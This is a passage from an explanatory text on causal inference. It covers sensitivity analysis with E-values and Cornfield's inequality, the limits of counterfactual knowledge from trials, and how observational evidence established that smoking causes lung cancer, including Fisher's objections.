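Gamma limits only the link between the hidden cause and the treatment. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, use two numbers. Let T be the largest ratio by which any level of the hidden cause is more common in one treatment group than in the other. Let R be the largest ratio by which the hidden cause changes the risk of the outcome. The most that the confounder can inflate a risk ratio is the joint bounding factor:

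B = T × R / (T + R − 1)

In the worst case, every treated person has the trait, and so does a fraction 1/T of the untreated. If the treatment does nothing, the risk among the treated is R times the risk for someone without the trait, and the risk among the untreated is R/T + 1 − 1/T times that same risk. The ratio of the treated risk to the untreated risk is then B. Ding and VanderWeele prove that no confounder or combination of confounders with the same T and R can produce a larger ratio. Their result extends an inequality from the 1950s debate over smoking.

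VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, apply the formula for B to a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants. The study had not adjusted for smoking. If maternal smoking raised the risk fourfold and was twice as common in the formula-fed group, B would be 4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. Adjusting for smoking could then lower the risk ratio to no less than 3.9 / 1.6 = 2.4.

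Analysts rarely know T and R, so VanderWeele and Ding proposed a summary called the E-value. It is the smallest value that T and R could both have if the confounder is to account for the whole risk ratio. Setting T = R = E and B = RR, the observed risk ratio, gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. In the recovery example, the risk ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. A trait would be a confounder of this strength if all treated people and 29% of the untreated had it, and if 60% of people with the trait recovered, compared with 17.6% of people without it. About 30% of the untreated would then recover, as in the records, even if the treatment had no effect.

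The table gives VanderWeele and Ding's examples. The last column uses the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, to allow for chance.

| Comparison | Risk ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula feeding and respiratory death | 3.9 (1.8 to 8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and the mother's ovarian cancer | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukemia | 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

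The leukemia result is more statistically significant than the ovarian cancer result, but a weaker confounder could explain it.

### What an E-value does not show

An E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it can't show whether a strong confounder exists. A ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.41 whether confounding in the field is usually severe or mild. How to interpret an E-value also depends on what the analyst has already adjusted for. VanderWeele and Ding compare two studies with an E-value of 2.5, one adjusted for several measures of social status, including income, occupation and wealth, and the other only for college education. The first is more robust, because a confounder would have to be that strong even after those adjustments.

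A confounder can explain a result even if one of its links is weaker than the E-value, as long as the other is strong enough. With a risk ratio of 2, a confounder that is only 2.5 times as common among the treated is enough if it raises the chance of the outcome sixfold. A confounder that reaches the E-value on both links may still not explain the result. If 34% of treated people and 10% of untreated people had a trait that multiplied the chance of recovery by 3.41, the trait would produce a risk ratio of only 1.47.

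In *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) objected that such an easy calculation gives researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding, and that other biases may still undermine a result. They also argued that a high E-value is less reassuring if there may be dozens of hidden confounders, because their combined effect could be large. For example, if ten factors each raise a risk by 20%, people with all ten have about six times the risk of people with none. How much the factors bias a comparison also depends on how unevenly they are spread between the groups.

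A later review by Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) supports the first objection. It found that few papers using E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results. The E-values in those few papers overlapped with those in the rest, so researchers drew different conclusions from similar numbers.

*Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value* (2019), a reply by the method's inventors, attributes part of the criticism to misreading. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) accepts that people can misuse the E-value and calls for reporting guidelines. It also points out that 52 of the review's 69 comparison papers, none of which used E-values, apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. With an E-value, readers at least know how strong a confounder to look for, but they still need knowledge of the subject to judge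 whether one is likely.

### Comparing hidden causes with recorded ones

Analysts often judge whether a confounder of a given strength is plausible by comparing it with recorded variables. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a formal version of this comparison in 2020. They measure a confounder's strength by how much of the remaining variation in the treatment and in the outcome it explains, after adjustment for the recorded variables. Their robustness value is the share of this remaining variation that a confounder would have to explain in both the treatment and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents the robustness value alongside the E-value as a common measure of sensitivity.

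Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a survey of refugees from Darfur. People injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher than others on a 0-to-1 scale of support for peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. They chose the respondent's sex as a benchmark, which they argued was one of the most important influences on who was injured. A hidden cause as strongly related to injury and attitudes as sex is would lower the estimate to 0.075, and one three times as strong would lower it to 0.030.

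This comparison depends on the assumption that no hidden cause is much stronger than the benchmark, and the data can't confirm that. The benchmark's strength is also uncertain, because a hidden cause related to a recorded variable can make that variable look more or less important than it is. Cinelli and Hazlett deal with this by considering only the part of the hidden cause that is unrelated to the recorded variables.

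Researchers also tend to record what is easy to record, which may not be what matters most. In the job-training comparisons, work history mattered far more than demographic variables. An analyst who had only demographic data and assumed that no unrecorded variable mattered more would have greatly underestimated the bias.

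## What stays unknown even after a perfect experiment?

Suppose a very large trial randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, and half of each group recover. The drug's average effect is zero. It may do nothing for anyone, or it may save half of the patients, who recover only with it, and harm the other half, who recover only without it. The recovery rates would be the same in either case, so enrolling more patients would not show which is true.

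Nobody can observe both of a person's potential outcomes, the one with treatment and the one without. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) traces this fundamental problem of causal inference to the statistician Paul Holland. A trial shows how common each outcome is, but not how the two combine in the same people. How they combine is a counterfactual question, the third of Pearl's levels.

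### Models that no experiment can separate

In Emadi's minimal example, X and a noise term U are independent coin flips, each equal to 0 or 1. In the first model, Y = U. In the second, Y is the exclusive-or of X and U, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| U | X | Y in the first model | Y in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

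In both models, Y equals 1 half the time whatever value an experimenter gives X, and setting Y doesn't affect X. Every experiment on X and Y therefore gives the same results under both. But U is fixed within a single case, so changing X never changes Y in the first model and always changes it in the second. If X is the drug and Y is recovery, the first model describes the useless drug and the second the drug that saves half of the patients and harms the rest.

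Emadi also considers larger systems, in which each output combines its own coin flip with an unknown selection of inputs. With ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 100 possible connections. Ten experiments were enough to check all 100 possible wires on the control panel described earlier, but in this system no number of experiments on the recorded variables reveals any connection. To find one, an experimenter would have to hold an output's coin flip fixed while changing an input.

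Assuming faithfulness would rule out the second model, because X affects Y there even though the two are independent. But counterfactuals can stay unknown even when no effects cancel exactly.

### How many people does a treatment save?

Suppose 70% of patients recover with a treatment and 40% recover without it. The treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, but many mixtures of patients could produce these figures.

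| Type of patient | Fewest saved | Unrelated outcomes | Most saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with treatment (saved) | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Recovers only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Recovers either way | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Recovers in neither case | 30% | 18% | 0% |

The share of patients saved minus the share harmed must equal the average effect of 30 points, so at least 30% are saved. Only 60% of patients would fail to recover without treatment, and everyone saved belongs to that group, so at most 60% are saved. The share harmed is 30 points lower than the share saved, so it is between 0% and 30%.

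Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, distinguish three quantities, which have these ranges in the trial:

| Quantity | Definition | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | Chance that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without treatment | 43% to 86% |
| Probability of sufficiency | Chance that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment | 50% to 100% |
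| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | Chance that a patient recovers with treatment and not without it | 30% to 60% |

The third quantity is the share saved. Dividing it by the 70% who recover with treatment gives the first quantity, and dividing it by the 60% who don't recover without treatment gives the second.

### What people's choices reveal

Tian and Pearl showed that observational data can narrow these ranges, even when confounding makes the data misleading about the average effect. Suppose half of patients outside the trial choose the treatment. If 80% of them recover, compared with 70% of those who decline it, then 75% recover overall.

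If everyone took the treatment, only 70% would recover, so at least 5% of patients must be better off for having declined it. This means the treatment would harm at least 5% and save at least 35%. Any patient it would save must have either taken it and recovered (40% of all patients) or declined it and not recovered (15%), so it can save at most 55%. The treatment therefore saves between 35% and 55% of patients and harms between 5% and 25%.

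*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives an invented example in which combining trial and observational data yields exact answers. The drug in the example has the same trial results in women and men, but the people who choose it fare differently.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive if everyone takes the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive if nobody takes it | 21% | 21% |
| Survive among the 70% who choose it | 27% | 70% |
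| Survive among the 30% who decline it | 70% | 70% |
| Saved by the drug | 28% | 49% |
| Harmed by the drug | 0% | 21% |

Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (0.7 × 0.7). If every man took it, 49% would survive, so all the men who decline it would die if they took it. Since 70% of those men survive without it, the drug would kill 21% of all men (0.3 × 0.7). By similar reasoning, all the men who choose the drug would die without it, so it saves the 49% who choose it and survive.

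Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that these men are strange because every one of them avoids the option that would certainly kill him. Observational data usually leave a range of possible answers. Using the same trial results and another set of invented figures, Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, find that the drug saves between 28% and 40% of patients.

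The method also assumes that the trial and the observational data describe similar people, who would respond the same way whether they chose a treatment or a researcher assigned it. Dawid and Senn doubt that this holds in practice. They cite an arthritis study that compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centers and with ibuprofen at others. The two parts of the study had nearly identical designs, but their patients differed from the start, and even the patients who took lumiracoxib had different results in the two parts.

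### Assumptions that give a single answer

If the treatment harms nobody, an assumption called monotonicity, the share of people it saves equals the average effect, which is 30% in the example. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* notes that no trial can measure the share harmed, so an analyst needs other grounds for assuming it is zero. But data can sometimes refute monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the recovery rate among people who choose their own treatment must lie between the two trial rates. In the example it was 75%, above the 70% for treating everyone, so the treatment must harm someone.

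A person's two outcomes could also be unrelated, which would give 42% saved and 12% harmed. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues for this answer when a model already includes every cause and only chance remains. He accepts that this condition is hard to establish in practice, except for systems people have built, such as computer programs.

If we know the formula for the outcome, we can work out what would have happened in an individual case, but even a perfect experiment can't always identify the formula. The forward model from the running example has the rule Y = 0.8X + 0.6V. If X is 2 and Y is 1, then V must be −1, so Y would have been −0.6 had X been 0. Now suppose the noise enters with the opposite sign whenever X is below 1. Every experiment would give the same results as before, because V is distributed symmetrically around 0, but Y would have been 0.6 had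 X been 0. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) therefore separates the part of a model that experiments can test from the part that the analyst must choose.

### Blame and the law

Courts often have to decide whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. The relevant quantity is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the person would not have become ill without the exposure. Tian and Pearl explain that courts have often required a relative risk (RR) above 2. If there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, so an RR above 2 makes it more likely than not that the exposure was necessary. A lower RR doesn't show that the exposure was probably unnecessary. If an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 15%, the probability that it was necessary in a given case could be anywhere from 33%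 to 100%. It is 33% if the exposure never prevents the disease.

In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, Mr. A took a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the drug seems responsible for only an eighth of deaths among people who take it. But Mr. A chose to take the drug, so he may differ from a typical trial participant. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) makes the same point about Ann, whose decision to take an aspirin is evidence about her health.

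Outside the trial, half of the population take the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who don't take it. The non-users who die make up 14 in 1,000 of the whole population. This equals the total death rate expected from the trial if nobody took the drug. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, which means the drug killed Mr. A.

A small change in the trial result would remove this certainty. If 15 in 1,000 trial patients had died without the drug, the probability that it killed Mr. A could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The extra deaths could all be among people who chose the drug, and there would be just enough of them to account for every user who died.

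Mr. B, who has survived without the drug, wants to know whether he can safely start taking it. Tian and Pearl calculate that his risk of death is between 0.2% and 3.1%, assuming that his susceptibility stays the same. They add that a trial could measure this risk directly by enrolling only people like him. No future trial could do the same for Mr. A, because the question is whether people who took the drug and died would have survived without it.

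### Do decisions need counterfactuals?

In 2000 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that causal inference doesn't need potential outcomes. As he and Senn restate the objection, claims about what would have happened to a person make sense only if the present state of the world fully determines the future. Even if it does, doctors lack the information to use such claims. They should choose the treatment with the highest recovery rate among similar patients, and trials can estimate that rate.

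Mueller and Pearl are seriously concerned about the 21% of men whom the drug in their example would kill. Dawid and Senn reply that acting on this figure could cost lives. If doctors gave each man harmed three times the weight of each man saved, they would withhold the drug from men, and men's survival would fall from 49% to 21%. Doctors could instead raise it to 70% by asking each man whether he wants the drug and following his wishes, because the men who want it would die without it and the others would die with it.

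Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that trial and observational data together reveal counterfactual harm exactly when they show that treatment lowers average survival among those who would choose it or those who would decline it. In the earlier example with rates of 70% and 40%, 60% of the patients who declined treatment would have recovered with it, compared with 70% without it. Mueller and Pearl are therefore right that observational data can expose a danger that a trial alone would miss, but detecting it doesn't require counterfactuals.

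Counterfactuals matter to a decision-maker who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) compare a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have lived. Someone who gives harm twice the weight of benefit would therefore keep the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid this conclusion by comparing each player's chances of survival instead of treating the outcome with each gun as fixed. They would judge a choice between two snakebite antidotes with those same death probabilities differently if patients' genes determined which antidote failed, because switching to the safer antidote would then kill particular people whom the other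 would have saved.

Weighing harms can also produce circular rankings. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with three options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics beat no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics beat strong ones for at least half, but no treatment beats weak antibiotics for at least two thirds.

Koch and colleagues answer that such preferences are consistent if people rank whole sets of potential outcomes, including those that don't happen. They apply the roulette figures to a judge who can release defendants or demand bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants but cause the rearrest of another 12%, and a judge might reasonably give more weight to the second group. Their argument supports the judge's values, but the 14% and 12% come from assuming independence, and trials still can't show how large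 the two groups are.

### Giving the same person both treatments

A crossover trial gives each participant both treatments at different times, in random order. It may still not reveal both potential outcomes, because time and the first treatment may have changed the person before the second treatment begins. *Unbiased and Efficient Estimation of Causal Treatment Effects in Cross-over Trials* (2022) therefore describes the absence of carry-over, or lingering effects of the first treatment, as the fundamental assumption. The design also doesn't work for outcomes such as death or a permanent cure.

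Even without carry-over, a single crossover can't separate lasting differences between people from chance. Suppose every participant has a 70% chance of relief on a day with a painkiller and a 40% chance on a day with a placebo. After one day on each, 42% of participants will have had relief only on the painkiller and 12% only on the placebo. The drug may seem to have helped the first group and harmed the second, even though everyone had the same chances of relief. Giving each person both treatments several times would help, because lasting differences would show up repeatedly in the same people.

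Dawid and Senn describe a trial that gave each participant two formulations of a drug, twice each, and measured how much reached the blood. The trial found no evidence that the difference between the formulations varied from person to person. The average over all participants was therefore a better guide to each person's response than that person's own measurements.

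## How was smoking shown to cause lung cancer?

No ethical trial could make people smoke for decades, so the case that smoking causes lung cancer rested mainly on observational data. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from the disease rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained the rise, but deaths rose as fast in the countryside as in the cities with the best facilities. The main suspected causes were tobacco and air pollution from cars, tarred roads and coal fires.

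### The London hospital study

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who had diseases other than cancer. They matched each lung cancer patient with someone of the same sex and similar age, usually in the same hospital.

| | Lung cancer patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked regularly | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
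| Women who had never smoked regularly | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

A study that selects people by whether they are ill can't measure risk directly, but when a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. For men, the odds ratio was (647 × 27) / (2 × 622), or about 14. This figure is very uncertain because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers.

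The interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer, so they might have recorded heavier smoking for those patients. Doll and Hill checked this with 209 patients whom the interviewers wrongly believed to have the disease. These patients' recorded smoking matched that of the other patients without lung cancer. Patients might also have exaggerated their smoking to explain their symptoms, but those with other lung diseases reported about as much smoking as the rest of the patients without lung cancer.

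That left two rival explanations. Lung cancer might make people smoke, or something else might cause both. Doll and Hill rejected the first because the patients had always started smoking before their symptoms began. They rejected the second because they couldn't think of anything that would lead people to smoke and also give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. This was their weakest argument, since a common cause might exist even if nobody had thought of it.

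### Fisher's alternatives

The best-known critic was Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done most to establish randomized experiments. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) wrote that the matter could be settled by choosing teenagers at random, forbidding a thousand of them ever to smoke, and making another thousand smoke at least 30 cigarettes a day. He accepted that nobody could run this experiment. But he objected that the 19 studies said to confirm Doll and Hill's result had mostly repeated the same kind of observation, so they could all share the same flaw.

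Fisher suggested that early disease might prompt people to smoke. He estimated that lung cancer develops over about 15 years, and thought that slight irritation in the lungs during that time, too mild to notice, might lead people to seek comfort in cigarettes. However, about 44% of the smokers with lung cancer in the hospital study had smoked for at least 40 years. Irritation might have made some of them smoke more, but it is unlikely to explain why they started.

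Fisher thought it more likely that some people's genes made them prone both to smoking and to lung cancer. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that among male twins in Germany, smoking habits differed clearly in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (about half). Critics replied that identical twins might copy each other more. In *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), he answered with data on female twins, some of whom had grown up apart. Among identical pairs, habits were alike in 23 of 27 separated at or soon after birth and in 21 of 26 raised together.

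This was good evidence that genes influence smoking, but it didn't show that the same genes cause lung cancer, or that their effects are large enough to explain the correlation.

Fisher's last objection was that inhaling did not seem to raise the risk of lung cancer, as it should if smoke causes the disease. In the hospital study, 61.6% of smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the other smokers. Fisher remarked that anyone who blamed cigarettes should also believe that inhaling protects against cancer. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed, allowing for age and sex. But Fisher also pointed out that heavy smokers inhaled more often and had more cancer, so inhaling should have been more common among the cancer patients even if it was harmless. This was still a puzzle in 1958,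 but in a later study of about a million Americans, lung cancer deaths among male smokers rose with how deeply they said they inhaled.

Fisher smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco industry. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes the epidemiologist Paul Stolley, who thought Fisher sounded like "a man with an axe to grind". Even if Fisher was biased, researchers still had to address his alternative explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer.

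### Following British doctors

In 1951 Doll and Hill began a different kind of study, in which they asked British doctors about their smoking and then recorded what they died of. Because the doctors described their habits before they fell ill, a diagnosis couldn't influence their answers. In an interview in the archive of Cancer World (2017), Doll recalled that within two and a half years 37 of the doctors had died of lung cancer, all of whom had smoked.

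*Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports 1,052 deaths from lung cancer among 34,439 men followed for up to 50 years.

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men per year | Ratio to lifelong non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong non-smokers | 16.9 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 to 14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 7.7 |
| 15 to 24 a day | 233.8 | 13.8 |
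| 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 24.6 |

The statistician Joseph Berkson objected that such studies might enroll unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have been widest at first and then narrowed. Zwahlen (2009) recounts in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that the gap instead grew as the early studies went on.

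Smokers might also have been less healthy in general. In the doctors study they had more fatal accidents, probably because they drank more and took more risks, so there was certainly some confounding. But for 13 other cancers combined, the death rate was 62.6 among current cigarette smokers and 65.9 among lifelong non-smokers. If smokers had been more prone to cancer in general, their death rate from these cancers would probably have been higher too. The comparison is slightly biased, because it included only cancers that earlier research had not clearly linked to smoking.

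Former smokers were a harder problem for Fisher's theory. Quitting doesn't change a person's genes, so if genes were the whole explanation, it wouldn't lower anyone's risk. Fisher's supporters could reply that people who manage to quit have different genes from those who don't. But Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, found that stopping at 60, 50, 40 or 30 gained men about 3, 6, 9 or 10 years of life, respectively. Genes could explain this pattern only if people who quit earlier had steadily healthier genes.

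### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues reviewed the objections one by one in *Smoking and lung cancer*. To answer the genetic hypothesis, they calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose smoking has no effect. Let a be the risk of lung cancer for people with some hidden trait and b the lower risk for everyone else. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers is

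[b + p₁(a − b)] / [b + p₀(a − b)]

If b is zero, the risk ratio equals p₁/p₀. A positive b adds the same amount to the top and bottom, which pulls the ratio closer to 1, so it can never exceed p₁/p₀.

Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. For the trait to account for this, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. That is impossible if more than one in nine non-smokers have the trait, because more than 100% of smokers would then need it. Zwahlen notes that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least 60 times as common among them, and nobody could suggest such a trait.

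By the same reasoning, the trait must multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. These conditions are not enough unless one of the links is much stronger, which is why the E-value for a risk ratio of 9 is about 17. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) applies a stricter version to a gene with three genotypes, using a risk ratio of 10.7 from an American study. For the gene to explain that ratio, the odds of smoking and the risk of cancer would each have to differ between genotypes by a factor of at least 10.7, and one of them by at least 40.

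The inequality doesn't rule out such a gene, but a hidden cause could account for the records only if it were far stronger than any known influence on smoking.

### Why did lung cancer increase?

A population's genes change very little in a few decades, so they couldn't explain a fifteenfold rise in deaths. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it was this trend over time that defeated Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s. On its own, the trend doesn't rule out a more complicated theory in which the genes that make people smoke also make them vulnerable to something else that was increasing, such as car exhaust.

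Fisher attributed the rise in recorded lung cancer to better detection with X-rays and to the growth of cities. He also argued that the trends in men and women contradicted the case against tobacco, because smoking had increased far more among women while lung cancer was increasing faster among men.

Lung cancer develops long after a person starts smoking. Its incidence rises with roughly the fourth or fifth power of the time since they started (Peto, 1976, in *The Biology of Cancer*), so someone who has smoked for 40 years has 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who has smoked for 20. Few British men smoked cigarettes until the First World War, and few women did until about 30 years later, so in the 1950s few women had smoked long enough to develop the disease.

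This account implied that women's death rates would eventually catch up with men's, and they did rise. In the United States, women accounted for fewer than one in 12 lung cancer deaths in 1950, about one in six by 1968 and a quarter by 1979.

Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, still objected that recorded lung cancer deaths had risen at much the same time in both sexes, although women took up cigarettes 30 years after men did. Better diagnosis could explain a shared early rise, but not why Britain's death rate after the 1970s fell among men while it kept rising among women.

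Comparing non-smokers of each sex also tests whether men are more susceptible to lung cancer for reasons other than smoking. Among Londoners who had never smoked, women greatly outnumbered men. Doll and Hill calculated that if non-smokers of both sexes had the same risk, 15 of the 16 non-smokers with lung cancer in their London sample should have been women. All 16 were, so there was no sign that men were more susceptible, though the numbers were very small.

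### Hill's nine viewpoints

According to *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*, the dispute over tobacco led Austin Bradford Hill to give a lecture in 1965 on how to judge whether an association is causal. He proposed nine things to consider.

| Viewpoint | Question | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Yes, about ninefold or more |
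| Consistency | Do different kinds of study agree? | Yes, hospital studies and long-term follow-up |
| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to only one disease? | No, smoking causes many |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes, usually by decades |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Yes |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, smoke contains carcinogens |
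| Coherence | Does the claim fit other known facts? | Yes, including the later rise among women |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Yes, former smokers have lower risk |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Yes, soot and coal tar cause skin cancer |

Teachers often present these as a checklist, but *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* points out that Hill did not intend them as one. He warned that none of the nine could prove or disprove causation and that none was essential. For example, Doll and Hill first thought that smoking was linked only to lung cancer. Later research linked it to many other diseases, but this lack of specificity did not weaken the case that smoking causes lung cancer.

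The viewpoints are useful mainly for comparing rival explanations. For example, if lung cancer risk rises with the amount smoked, a hidden cause would have to be related to how much people smoke as well as to whether they smoke. This gradient isn't decisive, because a gene could influence both.

Hill partly agreed with Fisher about repetition. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes his view that results from the same form of inquiry don't always add much, but he gave a good deal of weight to similar results reached in different ways. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported on smoking, both repeated results and results from different methods were available. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined odds ratio of 5.4 for 25 case-control studies like the one in London, with individual results ranging from 0.8 to 35.4. For seven studies that followed people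 over time, it gives a combined death-rate ratio of 10.8.

### Later tests of the genetic hypothesis

Identical twins have the same genes, so genes alone cannot explain a difference in lung cancer risk between a twin who smoked and one who did not. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports that a 1996 study of identical twins with different smoking habits found more lung cancer among the smokers. Jacob Hjelmborg and coauthors published a larger study of Nordic twins in 2017. In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the twin who had smoked had 5.4 times the risk of the other (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). The ratio for non-identical pairs was almost the same, at 5.0.

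This comparison accounts for every gene, known or unknown, as well as most of the twins' upbringing. It doesn't account for whatever led only one of the twins to smoke, such as a different job or group of friends.

Fisher was right that some genes are related to both smoking and lung cancer. In 2008 three research teams found that variants in 15q25, a region of chromosome 15, were more common in people with lung cancer. The region contains genes for receptors that respond to nicotine, and smokers with the variants tend to smoke more. One copy raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30%, and two copies by about 80%.

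These effects are much too small to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. A common cause can't produce a risk ratio larger than the one for its own effect on the disease. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variants would make smokers' risk only about 1.8 times that of non-smokers.

Researchers disagree about how the variants act. Tyler VanderWeele and coauthors estimated in 2012 that most of the variants' effect on lung cancer did not come from carriers smoking more cigarettes, and found little effect in people who had never smoked. *Causation, mediation and explanation* warns that errors in measuring an intermediate step can make its role look too small. That is a serious concern here, because two people who smoke 20 cigarettes a day may inhale very different amounts of smoke. Either way, the variants mainly harm people who smoke, so they give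 little support to the idea that smoking is harmless.

### How passive was the evidence?

Some of the evidence came from animal experiments. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and coauthors painted tar from cigarette smoke, dissolved in a solvent, onto the backs of mice. Skin cancer developed in 44% of these mice and in none of those painted with the solvent alone. This showed that something in smoke could cause cancer, but not that people inhale enough of it to get lung cancer.

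People's smoking habits also changed for reasons unrelated to their genes. Cigarette companies expanded, and from 1939 young British conscripts could get cheap cigarettes. These changes were rough natural experiments, but interpreting them required knowledge that wasn't in the records, such as that genes change slowly and that lung cancer takes decades to develop.

Researchers have also tested ways to help smokers quit in randomized trials. In one that began in London in 1968, 1,445 male smokers at high risk of heart and lung disease received either advice to quit or normal care. After 20 years, lung cancer was 11% less common in the group that received advice, but the uncertainty was large enough that the advice may have had no effect. The American Lung Health Study enrolled 5,887 smokers with early lung disease. After five years, 22% of those in an intensive quitting program had quit for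 good, compared with 5% of the others. After 14.5 years, deaths from all causes were significantly lower in the program group, but the difference in lung cancer deaths was not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to measure the effect on lung cancer, so this result doesn't contradict the observational studies. If quitting lowers a smoker's risk to that of the former smokers in the doctors study, the program would prevent only about 12% of lung cancer deaths, because most people in both groups kept smoking. Reliably detecting such a small difference would take about 1,800 lung cancer deaths, and the trial had about 240. The trials support the claim that quitting saves lives, but most of the evidence about lung cancer in humans is still observational.

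### Why weak associations need more evidence

Zwahlen compares the reasoning of Cornfield and colleagues to Bayes' rule, with each kind of evidence shifting the odds toward one explanation. Three independent findings that are each five times as likely if smoking causes cancer as if it does not would multiply the odds by 125. Three studies with the same flaw would raise the odds much less. The evidence on smoking was strong because its sources had different weaknesses. Interviewer bias could affect the hospital study but not the trend in national death rates, and better diagnosis could affect the trend but not the comparison between twins.

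It also helped that Fisher proposed specific alternatives, which made predictions that researchers could check. Unspecified confounders make no such predictions, but the size of the effect limited how many of them were plausible.

Few associations in epidemiology are as large as the one between smoking and lung cancer. In the observational studies of hormone therapy that a trial later contradicted, women who took hormones had a 34% lower risk of heart disease, which means that women who did not take them had about 1.5 times the risk of those who did. To explain that difference, a trait that raises the risk would have to be at least 1.5 times as common among women who did not take hormones, and many differences in health and income are that large.

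Cornfield's argument is much weaker for smoking and heart disease. Ding and VanderWeele cite a study in which smokers were 1.7 times as likely as non-smokers to die of coronary disease, and another in which a bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers. A bad temper could therefore explain the whole association if it tripled the risk of coronary death. Researchers now have ample evidence that smoking causes heart disease, but they could not have established this from a ratio of 1.7 alone.

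## How do astronomy, geology and evolutionary biology find causes?

Astronomers can't move a planet and geologists can't repeat a mass extinction, but both have identified causes with great confidence. They often ask different kinds of questions from medical researchers. An epidemiologist may ask how much smoking raises the risk of cancer across a population, while a geologist may ask what caused a single event, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs.

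### Smoking guns

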